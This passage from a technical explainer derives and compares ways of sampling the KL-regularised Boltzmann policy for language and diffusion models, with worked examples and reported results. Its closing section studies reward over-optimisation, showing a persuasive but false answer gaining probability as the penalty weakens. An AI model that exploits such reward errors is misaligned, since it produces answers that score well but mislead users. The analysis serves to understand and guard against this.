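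Best-of-N has no such loss when the reward is simply correct or incorrect. It raises the pass rate from a to 1 − (1 − a)^N and, if it breaks ties at random, preserves the relative probabilities among correct answers and among incorrect ones. It therefore samples π* exactly, but at a β that varies by prompt because it depends on a. For N = 16, the matching β is 0.35 at a base pass rate of 1%, 0.27 at 10% and 0.09 at 50%.

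### How many draws are necessary?

Matching the distribution π* is harder than matching its average reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies how many answers a method must draw and score to get nearly as much average reward as some better policy π. The main quantity in its results is coverage, the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) under π. Coverage is low if the reference model often gives the answers that π favours.

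For the target in the four-answer example, coverage is 1.5 at β = 1 and 17.8 at β = 0.2. The largest ratio, which determines how many draws exact sampling needs, is 3.5 at β = 1 and 18.8 at β = 0.2. The two measures can differ far more if a few very rare answers have enormous ratios but little total probability. Exact sampling must reproduce those answers, whereas a method that only has to achieve a similar reward can mostly ignore them.

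Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N needs a number of draws roughly proportional to coverage. As N increases, one part of its shortfall shrinks in proportion to coverage divided by N, while another part, caused by errors in the reward, grows.

They also prove a lower limit for every method that draws and scores answers. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers, with rewards between 0 and 1. For any N up to about 1/ε, there is a case with low coverage in which every method that uses N draws falls short by an amount of order 1/N. A method therefore needs at least on the order of 1/ε draws to achieve the best possible guarantee, which is about 100 draws for an error of 0.01. This is a worst-case result, and easier prompts may need far fewer draws.

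Rejection sampling needs far fewer draws under a different penalty. As Huang and colleagues point out, the ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) can be exponentially large under the KL penalty. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, it can reach almost e^10, or about 22,000. Their method uses the α-divergence with α = 2, whose optimum grows linearly with the reward, so the largest possible ratio is 1 + 1/β, which is 11 at the same β. They chose this penalty mainly to protect against a faulty reward. Because it defines a different target distribution, it does not reduce the number of draws needed to sample π*.

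### Choosing one token at a time

Drawing complete answers wastes work on answers that go wrong early. To avoid this, one can try to sample π* token by token.

Let ψ(y₁…y_t) be the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the reference model might complete the partial answer y₁…y_t. Adding up π* over all complete answers that begin this way gives

π*(y₁…y_t|x) = π_ref(y₁…y_t|x) ψ(y₁…y_t) / Z(x)

Dividing this by the same expression for the partial answer without its last token gives the probability of that token:

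π*(y_t|x, y₁…y_{t−1}) = π_ref(y_t|x, y₁…y_{t−1}) · ψ(y₁…y_t) / ψ(y₁…y_{t−1})

Before the first token, ψ is Z(x), and after the last it is exp(r/β). The ratios for a whole answer therefore multiply to exp(r/β)/Z(x), which matches the Boltzmann formula. This method is exact, and it needs only one pass through the answer if ψ is known.

The quantity β log ψ is the soft value of a partial answer. It has the same units as reward and lies between the mean and the maximum reward of the possible completions. Suppose that in the four-answer example, A and D begin with "Yes", and B and C begin with "No". After "No", the reward is always 1, so the soft value is 1 at every β. After "Yes", the mean reward is only 0.18, because A is ten times as common as D. The soft value rises from 0.46 at β = 1 to 1.52 at β = 0.2, and approaches 2 as β goes to zero. When the penalty is weak, the small chance of reaching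 D makes "Yes" the better start.

The soft value is hard to compute because ψ is an average over all possible completions. One could estimate this average by sampling many completions of each partial answer from the reference model, but a 500-token answer with ten candidate tokens at each position and 100 completions per candidate would require 500,000 completions.

Even 100 completions may be too few, because rare completions can dominate the average. After "Yes" at β = 0.2, D contributes more than 99.9% of ψ, although only one completion in 11 is D. For a hard mathematics problem, the completions that dominate the average could be one in a million.

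### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo makes do with an approximate ψ. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a neural network to estimate ψ and leave the language model unchanged. They call the estimates twist functions. The software keeps K partial answers, known as particles, and repeats three steps:

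1. It extends each partial answer by one token, drawn from the reference model or another proposal distribution.
2. It gives each partial answer a weight, which is the new token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the proposal, times the ratio of the new estimate of ψ to the old one.
3. It draws K partial answers from the current K, with replacement and in proportion to the weights. This copies promising beginnings and drops poor ones.

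At the last token, the software uses the true exp(r/β) instead of an estimate. It then returns one of the K answers, choosing each with probability proportional to its final weight.

With exact values of ψ at β = 0.2, a partial answer beginning with "Yes" would get 13 times the weight of one beginning with "No". Sequential Monte Carlo corrects such an imbalance after one token, whereas importance resampling can correct it only after the answers are complete.

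The result becomes exact only as K goes to infinity, but it does so even if the estimates of ψ are poor. Poor estimates require more particles, because the software may drop partial answers that would have ended well. The software can also use good estimates to guide its choice of tokens, by multiplying the reference probability of each possible next token by its estimated ψ. With exact estimates, one particle would be enough.

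Zhao and colleagues tested this on a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, which continued the words "Once upon a time, there was a". The target was the model's distribution conditioned on a rare event, a classifier giving the story a more than 99% chance of being toxic. Such a sampler can help developers find rare bad behaviour before users do. Rejection sampling can need hundreds of thousands of draws here, and importance resampling from the base model generally found no qualifying story. Sequential Monte Carlo with the base model as proposal came close to the target with enough particles. When the learned estimates also guided the choice of tokens, it needed orders of magnitude fewer particles, and the copying step no longer made a difference.

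The product of the average weights over all steps is an unbiased estimate of Z(x). The average logarithm of this estimate is a lower bound on log Z(x), and a similar calculation gives an upper bound if one exact sample from the target is available. The KL divergence between any policy and π* contains log Z(x), so tight bounds on log Z(x) allow one to estimate the divergence closely.

Zhao and colleagues used this to compare single samples guided by the learned estimates with samples from a model fine-tuned with PPO. The tasks were writing toxic stories (now with a smoother target), writing one-star product reviews, and filling in 15 missing tokens before a given ending.

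| Task | Guided: KL(sampler‖target) | Guided: KL(target‖sampler) | PPO: KL(sampler‖target) | PPO: KL(target‖sampler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic stories | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| One-star reviews | 0.55 | 0.47 | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Missing text | 23.93 | 8.87 | 19.37 | 14.07 |

PPO minimises KL(sampler‖target), and it reaches a lower value than guided sampling on two of the three tasks. Guided sampling has the lower KL(target‖sampler) on all three, so it is less likely to miss outputs that the target favours. The large divergences on the third task show that learned estimates can be far from exact.

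These tests used small models and short texts. Guided sampling avoids fine-tuning the language model, but it still requires training a network to produce the estimates, and that network must be retrained if the reward changes.

Beam search also keeps several partial answers, but it always keeps those with the highest estimated values rather than choosing at random. It therefore searches for good answers but does not sample from π*.

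### Why a lower decoding temperature differs from a lower β

Most language-model software has a temperature setting for decoding, the step that turns token probabilities into text. At temperature τ, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ (squaring it at τ = 0.5, for example) and then renormalises. Lowering τ has a different effect from lowering β, even though β is also a temperature.

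One difference is that decoding temperature also sharpens the reference model's preferences. We can see this by treating each of the four answers as a single token and starting from the target at β = 1.

| Change | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.239 | 0.390 | 0.195 | 0.177 |
| Halve β | 0.076 | 0.338 | 0.169 | 0.416 |
| Halve the decoding temperature | 0.205 | 0.546 | 0.137 | 0.112 |

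Halving β makes D, the best answer, the most probable, but halving the decoding temperature makes D rarer because it shifts probability toward answers that are already common. The lower temperature also makes B four times as likely as C, whereas changing β leaves their ratio at two to one.

The other difference arises because answers have many tokens. Decoding temperature changes the distribution of one token at a time, which doesn't sharpen the distribution over whole answers in the same way. Dai and Du show this with an example in which an answer can begin with "left" or "right". "Left" leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and "right" leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each.

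Squaring the probabilities of whole answers gives "left" a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and "right" a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so "left" has a probability of 57% after renormalising. Squaring the token probabilities instead gives "left" the same weight but "right" a weight of 0.6² = 0.36, so "left" has a probability of only 31%. A low decoding temperature therefore favours tokens that lead to many moderately probable answers over tokens that lead to a few very probable ones.

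The difference again comes from future completions. The correct weight for "right" is 0.36 times the sum of the squared probabilities of its three completions, and that sum is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. For "left", the sum is 1. Computing such sums for a real language model is as hard as computing a soft value.

### Power sampling

The power distribution is proportional to π_ref(y|x)^α, where α > 1. It is a Boltzmann distribution whose reward is the reference model's own log probability, with β = 1/(α − 1), so it requires no separate reward model or automatic check.

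In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tested whether sampling from this distribution improves reasoning. Yue and colleagues had concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing reasoning more reliable. If so, sharpening the base model directly might have a similar effect.

One can use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which starts from one answer and changes it repeatedly. At each step, the algorithm picks a random position in the current answer and writes a new ending from there. It then accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable both versions are under the target and how likely it was to propose each. The partition function cancels, so there is no need to compute it. For example, suppose the target is proportional to the reference model's probability raised to the power α, and the algorithm draws new endings from the reference model. If the new ending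 is half as probable as the old one under that model, the algorithm accepts it with probability (1/2)^{α−1}, which is 1/8 for α = 4.

The same algorithm can sample π*. If the new endings come from the reference model and the answers have a fixed length, the algorithm always accepts a change that raises the reward and otherwise accepts it with probability exp((r_new − r_old)/β). Physicists use the same rule to simulate systems in thermal equilibrium. Karan and Du note that Faria and colleagues applied Metropolis–Hastings with an external reward to machine translation in 2024.

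The algorithm becomes exact only as the number of steps goes to infinity, and the number needed to get close can grow exponentially with the length of the text. To make the problem easier, Karan and Du built each answer in blocks of 192 tokens and ran ten steps after adding each block. They set α = 4, which corresponds to β = 1/3, and drew new endings at a decoding temperature of 1/4. For answers of about 680 tokens, they estimate that this generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding.

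They compared the results with those of GRPO training on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one answer per problem. MATH500 contains competition mathematics problems, and HumanEval contains programming problems.

| Model and test | Base model | Low decoding temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
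| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

With the two Qwen models, GRPO scored about 4 points higher than power sampling on mathematics, the subject used for its training, but 4 to 6 points lower on programming. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GRPO led by 1.0 and 3.6 points. The Phi results are less informative about power sampling, because GRPO hardly improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

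Lowering the decoding temperature accounts for most of power sampling's improvement over the base model. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it added 19 points, and power sampling added another 6. Comparing power sampling only with the base model would therefore overstate the benefit of its extra computation.

Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above 1, and at large k it matched the base model. The power distribution favours common answers, but at α = 4 it evidently leaves enough probability for others. This also suggests that sharpening alone doesn't explain the loss of variety under GRPO.

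*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found much weaker results from power sampling on harder problems. It applied the method with the same α and number of steps to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. It compared the results with those from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, and from ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6.

| Problems | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling |
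|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| AIME 2022–2024 (90 problems) | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Power sampling did no better than greedy decoding, which takes a small fraction of the compute. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is often very probable under a language model, so a target that gives extra weight to probable text may make repetition more likely.

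The two experiments differ in model, problem difficulty and response length. The AIME responses could be up to 8,192 tokens long, so ten steps per block may have left them further from the power distribution. Either way, high probability under the base model seems to be a useful guide to correctness on problems the model can often solve, but less so on those it rarely solves.

Other researchers have looked for ways to sample the power distribution with less computation. *Power-SMC* (2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo, drawing proposals at a low decoding temperature and weighting them to correct for the difference from the power distribution. According to *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), Ji and colleagues estimate the missing factor for future completions by sampling a few of them. That paper's own method runs Metropolis–Hastings steps mainly where the next token is uncertain.

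### Changing β after training

Developers who have already fine-tuned a model at one β can approximate the result of another β without training again. Let π_β be the target at β, and suppose we want the target at β/s, where s above 1 means a weaker penalty. The Boltzmann formula gives

π_{β/s}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^s

The ratio in brackets is proportional to exp(r/β), so raising it to the power s gives exp(s r/β). The two models are enough to compute this ratio, without evaluating the reward. In the four-answer example, squaring the target at β = 1, dividing by the reference probabilities and renormalising gives exactly the target at β = 0.5.

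*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo et al., 2024) makes this practical by applying the formula to each token. A language model computes a raw score for every possible next token, then converts the scores to probabilities. The method runs both models and adds their raw scores, with weight s on the fine-tuned model and 1 − s on the reference model, before this conversion. This takes about twice the time and memory of ordinary decoding.

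Mixing token by token is only an approximation, because renormalising at every token ignores how the change affects later tokens. A low decoding temperature doesn't sample the power distribution for the same reason. In the example with "Yes" and "No", moving from β = 1 to β = 0.5 should give "Yes" a probability of 49%, but the mixture gives it 29%. As a result, D gets 25% instead of 42%. The error is small when moving from β = 1 to β = 2, where the mixture gives "Yes" 48% instead of 46%. Dai and Du note that importance weights or sequential Monte Carlo can remove this error.

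The approximation worked well in practice over a wide range of β. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model to summarise Reddit posts with β = 0.1, then used mixing to imitate values from 0.2 down to 0.01. For comparison, they trained a separate model at each value. When a larger language model compared summaries of 1,000 posts, the mixed and retrained models generally did about equally well. With both methods, a β below 0.1 gave better summaries.

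Equal success rates don't prove that the two distributions are the same. The exact formula also assumes that the fine-tuned model reached its own target. In a simpler test, which rewarded summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, Liu and colleagues also compared the distributions of lengths and found them similar for mixed and retrained models.

The method fails when s is too large. Text from a 7-billion-parameter chat model began to lose coherence at s = 10. In a task of rewriting arguments as natural prose, s = 2 reduced invented content, but at s = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and added meaningless fragments. Liu and colleagues suggest using the mixture to find a promising β and then retraining only at that value, which avoids running two models for every answer.

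## Does the result hold for diffusion models of images and molecules?

The derivations of π* don't depend on the output being text, so the Boltzmann formula also gives the best policy for a model that generates images or molecules. Training such a model to reach that policy is harder, because the usual penalty applies to the whole process that turns noise into an output. The optimum under that penalty is the Boltzmann distribution only if the process has a special form.

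### How a diffusion model generates an output

A list of real numbers can describe an image or the positions of a molecule's atoms. In this section, x stands for such a list, and the formulas leave out the prompt. The reference model has a probability density p_ref(x), and an integral replaces the sum over outputs:

p*(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = ∫ p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) dx

A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise. During training, a network learns to predict real images from mixtures of those images and random noise in varying proportions. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. The network's predictions determine the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy images and points towards more probable ones. Flow-matching models are closely related but predict a velocity instead. *Adjoint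 Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) treats both kinds of model together, because the velocity and the score can each be computed from the other.

A diffusion model can generate deterministically, so that the starting noise determines the output, or it can add fresh noise at every step and remove correspondingly more. With a perfect network, both procedures produce the same distribution of outputs.

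Computing the target's score doesn't require Z, because taking the gradient of log p* removes the constant log Z. The result is the reference model's score plus ∇r(x)/β. This formula holds only for finished outputs, though, and most of the generation process works on noisy ones.

### Two Gaussian examples

Suppose that the output is a single number and the reference model is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the reward is linear, r(x) = cx, the exponent of the target is

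−x²/2 + cx/β = −(x − c/β)²/2 + constant

The target is therefore a normal distribution with mean c/β and variance 1. A weaker penalty moves the outputs further but doesn't change their spread, because the two terms in the earlier formula for the rate of change of entropy cancel. The KL divergence from the reference model still grows, as (c/β)²/2. With c = 1, it is 2 nats at β = 0.5 and 50 nats at β = 0.1. In the second case, the typical output is 10, a value the reference model would practically never produce.

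If the reward has a peak at m, r(x) = −k(x − m)²/2, the target has

mean = m · (k/β)/(1 + k/β) and variance = 1/(1 + k/β)

For k = 1, m = 2 and β = 0.5, the mean is 1.33 and the variance is 0.33. As β goes to zero, the outputs gather at 2. A reward of +kx²/2, which is higher for extreme values, instead widens the distribution to a variance of 1/(1 − k/β). If β ≤ k, Z is infinite and no best policy exists.

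Weakening the penalty by lowering β therefore leaves variety unchanged when the reward has a constant slope, but reduces it further and further when the reward has a peak.

### How the starting noise biases the result

A language model gives the probability of any finished text, but a diffusion model doesn't readily give the density of a finished image, because many paths can lead to the same image. Developers therefore usually penalise the KL divergence between whole paths from noise to output. Each small random step has a Gaussian density, so this divergence is easy to estimate. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* points out that it is an upper bound on the divergence between outputs. The reason is that

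KL(paths) = KL(outputs) + average KL(paths leading to a given output)

and the last term can't be negative.

Penalising paths can change the optimum. Every path begins with a random starting noise z, and fine-tuning normally leaves the distribution of z alone. The starting noise then acts like a prompt, because the objective has a separate optimum for each value:

p*(x|z) = p_ref(x|z) exp(r(x)/β) / Z(z)

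Here Z(z) is the average of exp(r/β) over the outputs that the reference model generates from z. Averaging over all starting noises gives the density of the outputs:

p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) · E[1/Z(z) | x]

The last factor is an average over the starting noises from which the reference model might have reached x. It lowers the density of outputs that come from promising starting noises. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the "initial value function bias".

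Suppose there are two equally common kinds of starting noise. One leads to output A 90% of the time and output B 10% of the time, and the other does the reverse. A has a reward of 0, B has a reward of 1, and β = 0.5. Overall, the reference model produces B half the time, so B has a probability of 88% under the Boltzmann distribution. Solving the problem separately for each kind of noise gives B probabilities of 45% and 98.5%, which average to 72%. The policy can't make up the difference by choosing the better starting noise more often.

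The bias is greatest when generation is deterministic. Each starting noise z then leads to only one output, so Z(z) cancels the reward exactly and the optimum is the reference model itself.

If the starting noise and the output are independent, Z(z) is the same for every z. The extra factor is then constant, so the optimum is the Boltzmann distribution.

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) works out the bias exactly for normal distributions with a quadratic reward. For the example with a peak at 2 and β = 0.5, its formulas give the following results.

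| Squared correlation between starting noise and output | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the Boltzmann distribution) | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 1 (deterministic) | 0 | 1 |

The bias resembles a stronger penalty, but changing β doesn't correct it exactly. A Boltzmann distribution with a mean of 1 would have a variance of 0.5, whereas the biased distribution in the second row has a variance of 0.38.

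### Adjoint Matching

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias by adding so much fresh noise early in generation that the output retains no information about the starting noise. If t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image, and the model mixes the two in proportions 1 − t and t, the strength of the fresh noise is

σ(t) = √(2(1 − t)/t)

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this schedule memoryless. It is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end, so their software offsets it slightly to avoid dividing by zero. Developers need the schedule only during fine-tuning and can generate images deterministically afterwards. The researchers prove that this is the only schedule that allows this switch while still giving the Boltzmann distribution.

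Their training method, Adjoint Matching, treats fine-tuning as a control problem of the kind Kappen studied, in which the cost of steering equals the KL divergence between paths. It repeats three steps:

1. The software generates images from the current model with the memoryless schedule.
2. It computes the gradient of the reward at each finished image and carries this gradient backwards through the reference model's steps. At each noise level, this gives a direction in which to steer.
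3. It trains the model by least squares, so that the difference between its velocity and the reference model's matches that direction.

The backward calculation omits some terms that require a lot of computation and average to zero at the optimum. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* explains that the calculation therefore generally doesn't give the true gradient along the path, although the optimum stays the same.

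Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method on a text-to-image model, using the learned reward model ImageReward. They multiplied the reward by λ, which has the same effect as a penalty strength of 1/λ. The table shows results for deterministic generation. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and HPS v2 is a model of human preferences that they didn't use in training. Diversity is an average distance between images generated for the same prompt.

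| Method | ClipScore | HPS v2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.32 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| Discrete adjoint, λ = 12,500 | 29.28 | 19.73 | 53.36 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.41 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.65 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

DRaFT-1 follows the reward gradient without a penalty and relies on early stopping. Adjoint Matching at λ = 12,500 reached about the same preference score and kept considerably more diversity, though its diversity was still a third lower than the base model's.

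These results don't show that training reached the Boltzmann distribution. The discrete adjoint method, an older way to solve the same control problem, has the same optimum at λ = 12,500. But after about the same training time, its images were much more diverse and scored much lower, so at least one of the two methods must have stopped far from that optimum. A small one-dimensional test is better evidence for the theory. In that test, training converged to the Boltzmann distribution with the memoryless schedule but not with constant noise.

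### Training without reward gradients

Adjoint Matching needs the gradient of the reward, which doesn't exist if the reward checks, for example, whether an image contains the right number of objects. It also must simulate a long random path for every image. *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (Bergmeister, Jegelka and colleagues, 2026) avoids both requirements by using a property of the optimum. With the memoryless schedule, the best policy changes which finished images are likely but not how noise turns a given image into its noisy versions. The last term in the equation for the KL divergence between paths is therefore zero at the optimum, and the penalty on paths equals the penalty on outputs.

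The RAM method generates an image with any sampler, scores it and adds noise as in ordinary training. The model then learns to reproduce the velocity towards that image, more strongly when the image's score is high. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, RAM matched the best reward of Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow-matching models, in 34 to 50 times fewer training steps.

RAM gains some of its speed by dropping a term for the cost of steering, so its fixed point generally differs from the Boltzmann distribution. Bergmeister and colleagues show that the two agree exactly for a normal reference distribution with a linear reward. In other cases they agree to first order in the reward, so the approximation is most reliable when the penalty is strong.

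*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* tests how much diversity a stronger penalty preserves in RAM. The penalty is the squared difference between the velocities of the fine-tuned and base models. On a test of whether images contain the right objects in the right arrangement, the base model had a diversity of 0.302. When RAM first reached a score of 0.95, its diversity was 0.163, 0.170 and 0.184 with penalty weights of 1, 2 and 3, respectively. With a weight of 4, it never reached that score. Each penalty weight has a Boltzmann target with a different mean reward, so the runs can't all be at their targets when they reach the same score, and the comparison is of the paths they take during training.

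The same paper adds a reward for images that are far from the model's other images and close to the reference model's. The optimum still has the Boltzmann form, but the reward in the exponent now depends on the optimal distribution itself, so the formula is an equation that must be solved for that distribution. At a score of 0.96, three versions of this approach had diversities of 0.193 to 0.225, compared with 0.174 for RAM alone.

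Another approach avoids paths altogether. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) proposes generating complete outputs from the reference model, keeping some of them by a form of rejection sampling, and training on those. Acceptance depends only on the finished outputs, so the starting noise causes no bias.

### Steering a model during generation

Software can also steer an unmodified diffusion model towards high rewards while it generates, a technique called reward guidance. For a noisy state x_t, the exact term to add to the score is

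∇ log E[exp(r(x)/β) | x_t]

where the average runs over the finished outputs that the state might lead to. Multiplied by β, the logarithm is the soft value of the noisy state. At the last step only one finished output remains possible, and the term becomes ∇r(x)/β.

Most practical methods estimate the average from very few predicted outputs, often just one. With one prediction, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so on average the software follows the gradient of the expected reward. This gives the correct direction for a normal reference distribution and a linear reward, but if the reward has a peak, the pull toward it is too strong. For the example with a peak at 2 and β = 0.5, Dandapanthula and Boffi's formulas give these results.

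| Method | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact guidance | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Guidance from one prediction | 2.15 | 0.14 |

The approximate method overshoots even the peak of the reward, and its result has less than half the target's variance. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that using n predictions instead of one moves the result by at most an amount proportional to √(log n), so adding predictions helps very slowly.

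They propose a correction that takes less computation: multiply the reward gradient by 1/(1 + (k/β)v), where v is the variance of the finished output given the current noisy state. In the example, this factor rises from 1/3 at the start to 1 at the end and makes the guidance exact. For real images, nobody knows v, so developers have to tune it. Dandapanthula and Boffi tried the correction on FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters, using a reward for blueness. Ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while the corrected version kept it orange and turned the background blue. These pictures were selected to illustrate the effect and don't measure it.

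Approximate guidance can also leave outputs too spread out. Suppose the reference distribution has two equal, well-separated peaks, and the reward is 1 on the right-hand side and 0 on the left. At β = 0.5, the target gives the right-hand side 88% of the probability. But the reward is flat on each side, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and approximate guidance leaves the split at 50–50 however many predictions it uses. Best-of-N raises the right-hand side's share to 1 − 2^{−N}, which is 87.5% for N = 3, close to the target, but 99.9% for N = 10, so the right N depends on β.

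Dandapanthula and Boffi cite work by Moitra and colleagues showing that exact sampling from the target is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards, so computer scientists don't expect any efficient method to work in every case.

### One training run for many rewards

Some rewards allow exact guidance at no extra cost. Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, start from an embedding φ(x), a list of numbers that a separate network computes to represent the content of x. They add random noise to the embedding of each training example and train a generator to produce the example from the noisy embedding. By Bayes' rule, the ideal generator then samples from

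p_ref(x) exp(a·φ(x) − (γ/2)‖φ(x)‖²) / Z

where the noisy embedding determines the vector a, and the noise level determines γ. This is the Boltzmann distribution for a reward that is linear or quadratic in the embedding. After training, a user can pick any reward of this kind, and any penalty strength, by feeding in a suitable a and γ.

The example with a peak at m is the simplest case. Its reward gives exactly the same distribution as the posterior after measuring x with a random error of variance β/k and getting m.

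A diffusion model that generates the embedding along with the image can make the change by running the same network on shifted inputs. Karczewski and colleagues built such a model for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and rewarded a linear estimate of aesthetic quality. At a moderate reward strength, single images matched the best of 16 ordinary samples in aesthetic score and realism, with a sixteenth of the computing time. Up to that strength, the results also agreed with an estimate of the exact target obtained by reweighting ordinary samples. Stronger rewards made the images less realistic.

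The method worked less precisely for a language model that generates molecules as text. It moved properties such as molecular weight in the intended direction, but the output distribution's KL divergence from the target was still about half that of the unmodified model. The other limitation is that the method can only approximate rewards that aren't linear or quadratic in the embedding.

### When the reward is a physical energy

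For molecules, the energy in the Boltzmann formula can be a physical energy. A protein constantly changes shape, and at equilibrium each shape x has a probability proportional to exp(−E(x)/k_B T), where E(x) is the shape's energy. At room temperature, a shape with an energy 1 kilocalorie per mole lower than another's is about five times as likely. The temperature is that of the protein's surroundings, so developers can't choose it to suit their training.

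Using −E as the reward and k_B T as the penalty strength doesn't quite give this distribution, because the optimum still contains the factor p_ref(x). If the reference model already matched the physical distribution, fine-tuning would count the energy twice and produce exp(−2E/k_B T), the distribution at half the temperature. The reward that gives the correct result is

r(x) = −E(x) − k_B T log p_ref(x)

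The added term cancels the reference model. Dai and Du describe the same conversion between two forms of energy, but it requires the density p_ref(x), which diffusion models don't readily provide.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Protein Conformation Ensemble Generation with Physical Feedback*, avoid the problem by training on relative probabilities. Their method, Energy-based Alignment, computes the energies of a few known structures of the same protein with a force field, a standard approximation to the physics. It gives each structure a target share proportional to exp(−E/k_B T) within the group, then trains the diffusion model to match these shares. The partition function over all possible shapes cancels, as it does in DPO. They show that a version with a reference model becomes DPO when each group has two structures and the temperature goes to zero.

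On ATLAS, a collection of simulated protein motions, the fine-tuned model produced more accurate sets of structures than earlier generative models. This does not show that the model samples the physical Boltzmann distribution. Training compares structures only within small groups and uses the model's error in removing noise in place of a structure's log probability.

Other methods learn to sample from an energy function without any example structures. *Adjoint Sampling* (Havens et al., 2025) adapts the theory behind Adjoint Matching and reuses each energy calculation for many training updates, because accurate energies take a lot of computation. *Adjoint Schrödinger Bridge Sampler* (2025) drops the requirement that the starting point and the output be independent, so generation can start from distributions other than the usual noise. Both methods have generated three-dimensional shapes for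 many molecules.

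## What happens when the reward is wrong?

A reward is only a measurement of what developers want, and the Boltzmann formula applies to its errors as much as to its accurate part. Suppose that the measured reward of an answer is its true value v plus an error δ. The target distribution is then

π_ref(y|x) exp(v(x,y)/β) exp(δ(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

If the reward overrates one answer by δ and scores all the others correctly, that answer's odds are exp(δ/β) times what they would be under the correct reward. For an error of half a point, this factor is 1.6 at β = 1, 148 at β = 0.1, and about 5 × 10^21 at β = 0.01. Adding the same error to every answer's reward doesn't change the distribution.

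### Small errors everywhere, or a large error somewhere

Suppose every error δ is between −ε and ε. The factor exp(δ/β) then lies between exp(−ε/β) and exp(ε/β) for every answer. The errors also change Z by a factor in the same range, because the new Z divided by the old one is the average of exp(δ/β) under the correct target. An answer's probability can therefore change by a factor of at most exp(2ε/β). With ε = 0.05, this is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and 22,000 at β = 0.01.

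The loss of quality is much smaller than these factors suggest. For any policy, the measured and true versions of the penalised objective differ by at most ε. The policy that maximises the measured version therefore falls short of the true optimum by at most 2ε, whatever the value of β. If the errors are at most 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.1 points.

This guarantee requires a limit on the error for every possible answer, and a learned reward model comes with no such limit. It may be accurate on answers similar to the ones people compared and badly wrong on others. Suppose D in the four-answer example is persuasive but false, so its true value is 0 although its measured reward is 2.

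| β | Probability of D | Mean measured reward | Mean true value | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.050 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.416 | 1.34 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.942 | 1.94 | 0.06 | 2.65 |

As 1/β increases, the mean measured reward keeps rising, but the mean true value rises and then falls. The mean of any quantity changes with 1/β at a rate equal to its covariance with the measured reward. At first D is rare, so a high score usually means B or C, which really are good. Once the mean measured reward passes 1, at β ≈ 0.87, B and C score below average and lose probability to D. This is over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

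### Independent, normally distributed errors

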